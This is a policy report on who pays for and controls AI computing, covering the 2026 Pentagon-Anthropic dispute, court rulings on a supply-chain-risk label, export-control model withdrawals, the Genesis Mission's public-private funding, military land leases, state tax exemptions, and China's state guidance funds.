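Private funding has limits. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capital expenditure. In the same quarter of 2026, their combined free cash flow was negative $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua. Of the four hyperscalers, only Microsoft's was still positive. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, so the build-out increasingly depends on outside investors.

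## The Pentagon and Anthropic: what a government does when a supplier refuses its terms

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had refused to let the US armed forces use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to force it to supply the models on the government's terms. The government then tried to exclude Anthropic from military business and bought similar models from its competitors. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. None of these steps required the government to invest in AI.

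### Two limits on the use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, or about 0.0003% of GDP a year. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or support offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

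Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

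The Pentagon held that the government should decide which lawful uses of its software were acceptable. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier of essential military software creates uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful uses.

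Officials grew more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the inquiry raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

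On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, as Lin later pointed out. Using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label meant that the company endangered it.

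The Defense Production Act works best on a company that already makes what the government wants but has other customers ahead of it. The Pentagon could have placed a priority order for Claude, and Anthropic would have had to fill it before serving businesses. But the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that the company had already rewritten its terms for military customers, so the limits were negotiable. No court ruled on this, because Hegseth never used the Act.

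A change to the model would have been harder to compel. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and dropping a contract clause does not remove those refusals, so the government would have needed Anthropic to train a new version. The blogger jhallard, who is not a lawyer but spent several years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, doubts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the Act clearly allows the government to demand a product that does not yet exist. Officials would also struggle to specify in a contract exactly how the new model should behave. jhallard expects that the government would change the law in a serious enough crisis.

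The government would probably need authority from Congress to take over a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

Hegseth also had little need to compel Anthropic. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A government is more likely to compel a company when no other can supply what it needs.

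### Two labels and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The United States went to war with Iran the next day, and the military kept using Claude to support its operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a web post citing CNBC.

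Hegseth's order to contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its $200 million Pentagon agreement. The company told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The Pentagon formally applied the label in March under two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the label under each law in a different court, and the two courts came to opposite conclusions.

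| | Label under the 2010 law | Label under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
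| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Reason for the label, according to the court | Punishment for criticising the government | Refusal of a contract term |

The judges disagreed partly about how much control Anthropic had over Claude once the military was using it. The Pentagon first suggested that the company might switch the model off during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government dropped this argument and said instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The military tests each version before using it, and Lin thought the government had not shown why those tests would miss a problem.

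The appeals court thought control over future versions was enough, because the military cannot keep using an old model forever and Anthropic decides how to train the next one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law made its motives irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly.

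Lin had stronger evidence on why the government acted. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, to say the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April government officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Neither fact fits well with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals court's best answer was that Hegseth labelled Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and would have had the same reason to do so if the company had never criticised the government.

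The ruling could affect companies outside AI. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the label under the 2018 law still stands. Even Lin's ruling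 leaves the Pentagon free to end its own contracts with Anthropic.

### Buying from Anthropic's competitors

In early March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military commanders, had switched months earlier. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, but he did not say that it had stopped using Claude altogether.

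Michael also said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any developer can fall behind. The military insisted on second suppliers for its chips in the 1960s for much the same reason. By 2026 private investors had already paid for several competing models, so the Pentagon could buy more than one.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to these models, starting with Google's Gemini. By July the platform had nearly 1.7 million users, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Both are cleared for sensitive but unclassified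 information. OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Mil for military staff, who can use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not use GenAI.mil to build AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, or to connect the models to an email inbox. Those limits come from how the Pentagon runs its software, so a state-owned model would not remove them.

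As of early December the Pentagon had not announced a frontier model of its own. Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil are company models adapted for government users, and the companies paid for most of the research behind them. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training a new one.

### Computing and software in the 2027 budget

The Pentagon wants to own more of the computing that runs AI models. Its $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" request for fiscal 2027 would pay for data centres and chips, and an official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would also support AI across the rest of the federal government. The government would depend less on cloud companies if it had its own data centres, but it would still need developers to supply the models. Anthropic could have refused the Pentagon's terms just as easily if Claude had been running on military chips.

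The Pentagon requested more than $2 billion in software licences and engineering support for its commands. More than $1.5 billion was for wider access to Maven, according to Pub K Group's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a summary of contracting news. The Maven request alone is more than seven times the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement. This spending is procurement, and the suppliers would still own the software.

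Most of the money in a larger request would buy weapons, many of which would use AI, so it could easily be mistaken for spending on frontier AI. The request would raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other uncrewed systems, from $225 million in 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

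Congress has not been willing to pay for all of this. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence policy bill left out the $350 billion package meant to pay for the computing. The bill proposed a faster way to approve and deploy AI models and a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Senate appropriators added $3 billion to the regular defence bill for the autonomous warfare group, about a twentieth of the $55 billion request, as the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* shows.

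The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to paying for lasting programmes with one-time money. It pointed out that almost a year after Congress passed the previous package, the government had committed only half of the money. It also warned that such money does not continue under the temporary budgets that Congress often passes when it misses its deadlines. The committee was mostly concerned with munitions, but its objection applies at least as well to computing, because AI servers need replacing often.

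Michael said that without the reconciliation funds the Pentagon would have to make trade-offs, perhaps choosing cheaper autonomous weapons over more sophisticated systems. "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast," he said, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

### Competing with a war for money

Even buying AI can be difficult during a war. On 2 June Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt AI faster, and three days later he gave the national security agencies similar instructions. Adam Lackey, an executive at the military software company Onebrief, argued in War on the Rocks that the armed forces could not follow these orders without more money. He acknowledged that his company would benefit from that funding.

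The problem he described comes from how the Pentagon pays for software. The military buys most of its command software from its operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and flying hours. A separate software budget exists, but so far it is only a small pilot. The Iran war had drained the operations accounts. In May the Pentagon put the cost of operations at $29 billion and said the figure was incomplete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later estimated $34 billion to $42 billion. The Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours, and a commander who has to choose between flying aircraft and buying a planning tool will probably give up the tool.

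In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, of which $67.1 billion was for defence. The request included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions, but nothing specifically for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey conceded that emergency bills rarely have such narrow categories and that some of this money might reach AI software. He wanted a separate line for AI software because he expected commanders to spend any general increase on more urgent needs.

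His argument is more convincing about accounting than about the total. Military AI software costs much less than the war, so Congress could protect it without spending much. The same pressure would be far more serious for a large state AI programme, because a government that pays for data centres from its defence budget may have to cut back in wartime, just when it wants more AI. Private companies can keep building unless the war also frightens their investors.

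### Withdrawing models by export control

The government had more power over Anthropic as a regulator than as a customer. Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict what companies can send abroad without a licence. On 12 June it used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

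A week before the withdrawal, Trump had told the FBI and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Another order that month invited developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's analysis concluded that the government now had a licensing system in practice, because it had shown that it could keep a model off the market.

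This is a strong case of soft nationalisation. The government decided when customers could use a private company's best models, at almost no cost to taxpayers. Anthropic bore the cost of the withdrawal, including any sales it lost. But export controls can only stop or delay a model that a company has chosen to build. A government that wants a particular model still has to pay for it, or persuade or compel a company to build it.

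### What a seized lab could lose

Compulsion might damage the company the government wanted to control. jhallard illustrates this with a hypothetical continuation of the Anthropic dispute. The government first obtains Claude on its own terms, but within a few months competitors have better models. It then demands the latest version and finds that the model refuses some military tasks. After a legal battle, Anthropic has to retrain it.

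The company complies, but slowly. A few senior researchers resign, and others stop working late. Those who leave take unwritten knowledge with them, such as why an earlier training run failed. Other AI companies can hire them immediately because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Many leading researchers are already rich, so higher pay may not persuade them to stay. Meta hired top researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet jhallard judged in early 2026 that it had still not caught up. If a very rich company cannot easily buy a successful team, a government will probably find it even harder to take one by force.

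The essay also describes how government control could lead to state investment. In jhallard's account, investors worry that the government could seize Anthropic's technology, so they lend less and demand better terms. Anthropic has already promised to buy large amounts of computing and cannot pay for it without new money. Because its failure would also hurt the cloud companies, the government guarantees its loans and takes seats on its board. The government ends up responsible for a company that is no longer at the frontier.

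The essay overstates how certain the staff's resistance is. Some employees might stay because they are patriotic, or because they think a rival country would otherwise take the lead. The government could also give chips to a more willing company instead of seizing an unwilling one, and some military uses do not need the newest model. The Pentagon took a similar approach when it moved its work to Anthropic's competitors.

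Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports only part of the argument. Investors valued the company at well over $1 trillion when it went public in November, despite how the government had treated it. But Hegseth never made the company retrain Claude, and a court order had blocked part of his campaign against it since March. Investors have therefore not yet had to price in what jhallard fears most, a government taking control of the work itself.

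## Who pays for American public compute: the Genesis Mission, military land and tax relief

Federal agencies want more computing than Congress has funded. They have filled part of the gap by offering companies non-cash benefits such as research partners, future customers and land. State governments give up tax revenue to attract data centres and usually receive no computing in return.

### What the Genesis Mission is

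President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Department of Energy runs 17 of these laboratories, including Los Alamos. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reported that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on research each year.

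The mission uses AI in fields such as fusion and drug discovery, and gets the most capable general models from companies rather than trying to build them. In July 2026 the department showed a recording of the platform, in which a researcher chooses a model and receives a digital key to start using it. The narrator promised "No waiting on procurement", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

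Federal money reaches research teams as grants. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million, and by July it had awarded $250 million of it to 278 teams from 342 institutions. The largest award was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. In October it awarded another $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). If the July and October totals do not overlap, the department has awarded about $409 million, well above its original offer.

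Large teams had to bring a private partner. Companies made up a larger share of the first 278 teams than universities, national laboratories or nonprofit organisations, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The teams usually own whatever they invent, and the government gets the right to use it. In the 1940s, DuPont had to give the government its plutonium patents, but few companies would join on those terms in 2026.

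### How much of the $5 billion is new

In July 2026 the administration announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the Genesis Mission from more than 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not break down the total, and the contributions it lists include datasets and research facilities as well as awards.

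Officials put figures on less than half of it. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, announced over $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets. With the Energy Department's first awards, that makes:

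- $0.2 billion + $1.3 billion + $0.4 billion + $0.1 billion + $0.25 billion ≈ $2.25 billion

More than half of this identified money is the Pentagon's 2027 contribution, which depends on that year's budget. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's senior science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on the day of the announcement that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Agencies would therefore probably have spent much of the $5 billion on research anyway, and have now directed it towards AI. Even if all of it were new, it would equal about 0.015% of GDP, or two and a half days of the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

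### What Congress has voted

The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee the Genesis Mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) reports that the money would have come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. A House Science Committee paper describes it as money moved out of the Office of Science, the Energy Department's main funder of basic research. The same budget would have cut that office by $1.1 billion, or 13%, so on either account the $1.2 billion would have done little more than replace the cut.

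House appropriators left the new office out of the bill they reported in May 2026, and their report did not mention it. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill still listed the Genesis Mission among the policies it would advance, though appropriators wanted more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the newsletter of the American Geophysical Union (AGU (2026)). The bill would raise the Office of Science's budget by 3.3% to $8.525 billion and give its computing programme $1.175 billion, about 5% more than in 2026. It is an early step in the budget process, but it suggests that Congress would rather support AI through existing programmes.

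Congress has approved a small amount of money specifically for AI at the Department of Energy. The July 2025 tax and spending law gave the department's nuclear weapons agency $115 million for AI, to spend by the end of fiscal 2029. Two of the companies that later pledged support to the Genesis Mission each promised at least four times that amount.

### Sharing a supercomputer with its supplier

The department announced most of the mission's machines in October 2025. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first to open, in November 2026.

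| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | more than 4,000 from AMD | open since November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD, number not given | announced October 2025 |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 from Nvidia | planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 from Nvidia | announced October 2025 |
| Mission | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nvidia, number not given | planned for 2027 |
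| Vision | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nvidia, number not given | planned for 2028 |

The details of the Argonne machines come from Argonne National Laboratory, and those of the Los Alamos machines come from Bennet (2026), *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

The government gets the Lux supercomputer without paying for all of it. The chipmaker AMD supplied most of the hardware and part of the funding, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs the machine for the Department of Energy. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility expects Lux to provide 3.5 million node-hours a year. A node-hour is one server with eight AI chips working for an hour. Half of the node-hours go to the Genesis Mission and half to paying customers. AMD will use some of the second half to develop and test its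 own products.

A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six months, which is enough to keep about 40 servers running without a break. Paid access can therefore serve only a few customers at once:

- 1.75 million node-hours a year ÷ 2 = 875,000 for each six months
- 875,000 ÷ 175,000 = 5 customers, if AMD used none of the time itself

At Oak Ridge, a public laboratory runs the computer, and a company pays part of the cost in return for part of the use. This almost reverses the arrangement behind the American war factories of the 1940s, which companies ran for the government. The Department of Energy gets fewer hours than it would from a machine it bought outright, but it needs less money from Congress.

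It may also get the machine sooner. When the Department of Energy (2025) announced Lux, it credited the partnership with allowing construction at record speed, and the machine opened about 13 months later. The department announced the Los Alamos machines in the same month, and the first is due in 2027. This comparison overstates the partnership's advantage, because Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while the Los Alamos machines depend on newer Nvidia technology that the laboratory helped to design.

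Solstice will test this arrangement at a larger scale, with about 25 times as many AI chips as Lux. NVIDIA describes it as a partnership that includes "industry investments and use cases". Companies will presumably want more of the machine's time if they pay more of its cost.

### The companies' $2.4 billion

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists the pledges.

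| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| AMP | $100 million |
| Emerald AI | $100 million |
| Amazon Web Services | $50 million |
| Armada | $50 million |
| Crusoe | $50 million |
| Micron | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$2.4 billion** |

The total is about 15 times the $159 million in Genesis grants that the Energy Department announced the same day. It made up 40% of a package of science initiatives that the White House valued at more than $6 billion. Government, universities, philanthropy and other companies accounted for the rest.

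But the pledges and the grants are not really comparable. A grant is cash that a university can spend on salaries or equipment, while a credit is a promise not to charge for a service. A credit usually costs the company less than its face value, because companies normally charge more for a service than it costs to provide. The White House did not say how it valued the pledges, when the companies would deliver them or how agencies would divide them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

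Amazon Web Services, which gave more detail than most, will provide up to $50 million of credits over three years to researchers whose proposals it accepts. They can use the credits only under existing contracts, so Amazon is in effect giving a discount to customers it already has. If the other companies also spread their pledges over three years, the total would be $800 million a year, less than the roughly $1.1 billion Congress already gives the Office of Science's computing programme.

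The pledges also seem to overlap with earlier ones. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from the mission's partners, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. Google's share was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of their models. The July and October announcements add up to $3.2 billion, but in November Gil put the partners' contributions at $2.5 billion, possibly because he counted some of the July pledges within the October ones.

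The companies expect something in return. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, says that companies invest first "and then the revenue will flow". A scientist who builds a project on one company's chips or models may keep paying for them after the free credits run out. The government would then be an ordinary customer again, and might find it hard to switch suppliers.

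Anthropic pledged $150 million to a mission that the Pentagon also supports, two weeks after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Parts of the government can treat the same company differently, so a company in a dispute with one department has a good reason to be useful to others.

None of this is state investment, since the money goes from the companies to the government. In 2026 the Energy Department has added AI computing largely by offering companies access to its laboratories and scientists, while its regular computing budget has barely grown. This works well for research that needs a few thousand chips, but it would not give the government control of frontier AI, because the companies decide how much to offer and their pledges total little more than one day of the hyperscalers' capital spending.

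### Land for computing

The Army and the Air Force own large areas of land around their bases, and they are offering companies leases of up to 50 years to build data centres there. They will take part of the rent as computing capacity. The investment firm Carlyle has reportedly agreed to build at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

In this exchange the developer raises the money and owns the data centre, so its investors take the loss if demand is lower than expected. The military gives up the use of land and receives computing that it would otherwise have to ask Congress to fund. This appeals to a department whose $46 billion request for its own computing has stalled.

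Land on its own would not buy much computing. Suppose a base leased out 1,000 acres worth $10,000 an acre, and a company put a $10 billion data centre on them:

- Value of the land: 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million
- Share of the data centre's cost: $10 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.1%

A fair rent on $10 million of land would pay for a tiny part of the site's capacity. A developer would offer much more only if the base came with something scarcer than land, such as quicker permits, access to power or security that attracts government customers. Those advantages are worth most while developers struggle to find sites with electricity, so the services could lose bargaining power if the shortage eased.

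The length of the lease is also a problem, because AI servers last about six years and a developer would have to replace them about eight times in 50 years. A contract that promised the military a fixed number of today's chips would soon be worth very little. A fixed share of the site's capacity would hold its value better, but only if the developer kept buying new servers. If it stopped, the military would have an old building on its land and would have to pay for the next generation of chips itself.

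Taking rent as computing capacity also weakens Congress's control over spending. When the Pentagon asks for money to buy a data centre, appropriators can question the cost and refuse, as they have done with much of its 2027 request. They have less chance to do so when the Pentagon receives the same capacity as rent. The War Department similarly avoided scrutiny by hiding the cost of the atomic bomb from Congress, although leases are public contracts and involve far smaller sums.

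### What states give up

States compete for data centres mainly by not taxing what goes into them. Texas, Virginia, Georgia and Ohio all exempt qualifying data centres from sales tax on equipment such as servers. These exemptions, like other tax relief, do not count as state investment.

The exemption can still be expensive, because servers are the largest cost and wear out quickly. Take the same $10 billion data centre, with 65% of the money going on servers and networking equipment, as at Google, in a state with a 6% sales tax:

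- $10 billion × 0.65 × 6% = $390 million

The state would give up a similar sum about every six years, whenever the company replaced the equipment. It would also have little control over the total, because legislators set the rules of an exemption but companies decide how much to buy. The four hyperscalers' capital spending has roughly tripled in two years. If data centre purchases in a state grew at that rate, the exemption would end up costing about three times as much as a forecast that assumed steady spending.

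Auditors, including Virginia's, estimate how much revenue a state recovers for each dollar it gives up through the exemption. Data centres bring in other taxes, such as those on construction workers' wages, but that revenue counts as recovered only if the data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the share of data centres that came because of the exemption, which nobody can observe directly.

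The table assumes that every dollar of exempted sales tax comes with 60 cents of other state taxes. It shows what the state would recover under three assumptions about that share. The last column compares the state's revenue with what it would have collected without the exemption.

| Share that came because of the exemption | Recovered for each dollar exempted | Compared with no exemption |
|---|---|---|
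| 90% | 54 cents | 44 cents better off |
| 60% | 36 cents | 4 cents worse off |
| 30% | 18 cents | 52 cents worse off |

If 90% of the data centres came only because of the exemption, the state comes out ahead even though it recovers just 54 cents of each dollar of tax it waives. It could not have taxed those centres' servers without the exemption, so it loses only the 10 cents it would have collected from the rest. If the true share is 30%, the state loses 70 cents and recovers 18. With these numbers, it breaks even when the share is 62.5%.

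A low return in an audit may therefore reflect a good bargain or a bad one, depending on the share the auditor assumed. Companies have an interest in claiming that tax relief decided their choice, but electricity, land and fibre-optic connections also matter, and their effects are hard to separate. The example also leaves out public costs such as new roads, and whatever else the state could have done with the money.

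The share also depends on what other states do. If Virginia ended its exemption while its neighbours kept theirs, many companies might build across the border. If every state ended its exemption at once, most data centres would probably still be built in the United States, because sales tax adds only a few per cent to their cost and the companies are racing to build. State tax relief therefore probably affects where American compute is built more than how much is built.

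## China: state funds alongside private companies

Private companies such as ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent pay for most of China's AI models and data centres. The state plays a larger role in chips, in which it has invested heavily since 2014. Even so, many people believe that the state pays for Chinese AI, and in the United States this belief has strengthened the case for a government AI project.

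*Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates Chinese companies' capital expenditure on AI infrastructure at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) for 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. That is about 0.7% of China's GDP of roughly 140 trillion yuan. The four American hyperscalers are spending 2.2% of US GDP.

### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund invests state money in industries the government has chosen and tries to attract private money alongside it. It buys shares instead of giving grants. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that China had 1,863 such funds by mid-2023, with $912 billion in total. About 23% of the money went to companies that the paper classes as AI firms.

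A state fund is usually a partnership. A government agency runs it, can veto investments, and contributes money from taxes and sales of public land. The other partners are often state-owned companies or state banks. Officials call these partners' money "social capital", although much of it is public too.

*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* describes a different arrangement, in which professional managers choose the companies. Both accounts can be right, because most of the money passes through other funds first. For example, a province might provide 20% of the money for a privately managed fund. If that fund buys 10% of a robotics company, the province indirectly owns 2% of it, but the managers chose the company and the province does not appear among its direct shareholders. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the state funds' money took indirect routes like this.

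The state's rights over a company depend on how it invests. When a state fund buys shares directly, the government often gets a say in the company's decisions, as the Congressional Research Service notes. When the state invests through other funds, it relies mainly on rules about which industries and places those funds may invest in. Local governments often require a company to put some of the money back into the local economy.

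National funds can last 15 to 20 years, but the local officials and private fund managers further down the chain want results sooner. Officials change posts every three to five years and need something to show by then. Fund managers protect themselves with redemption clauses, which make a company buy back an investor's shares if it misses a target such as a stock market listing. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain such a clause, and that the founder is personally liable about two-thirds of the time.

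### Chips, start-ups and computing

The national chip fund, nicknamed the Big Fund, began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan, mainly from the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. The government added 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The 2024 sum alone is close to the $52.7 billion that Congress approved for the US chip industry in 2022. The fund has backed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, along with makers of memory chips and chipmaking equipment. By February 2023 it held minority stakes in at least 74 companies, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

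In January 2025 the government set up a separate National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It later launched a national venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan, which supports three regional funds around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern coast near Hong Kong. These finance smaller funds, typically run by private managers. Officials hope that the venture fund will mobilise a trillion yuan over its lifetime. The national government is contributing about a tenth of that, and most of the total would be regional and private money. The venture fund also invests in fields other than AI, such as quantum computing and drugs.

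China is also building a national computing network. Part of the plan, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", aims to send heavy computing work to western provinces, where electricity is cheaper. But many of the more than 500 data centres that developers and local governments proposed in 2023 and 2024 were in other regions.

Cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen give AI companies computing vouchers, a form of grant that pays part of the cost of renting compute. Unlike a grant to build a data centre, a voucher costs the city nothing until somebody uses the computing. Some provinces with plentiful power, including Gansu and Guizhou, have offered cheaper electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips. This discount is closer to tax relief than to a grant, and it offsets part of the cost of choosing Chinese chips, which generally need more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

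### State and private spending compared

Estimates of company spending differ mainly in which companies they include. Bloomberg's figure, cited in World Journal's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 中企主要投向硬體*, covers leading internet companies. Goldman Sachs's estimate, in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, covers Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. Rhodium Group adds up the spending plans of technology companies and telecom operators, including state-owned ones. The widest estimate, from researchers linked to the Chinese think tank China Finance 40 Forum, covers capital expenditure across the country. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that they added $60 billion for training and running models. This addition probably counts some rented compute twice.

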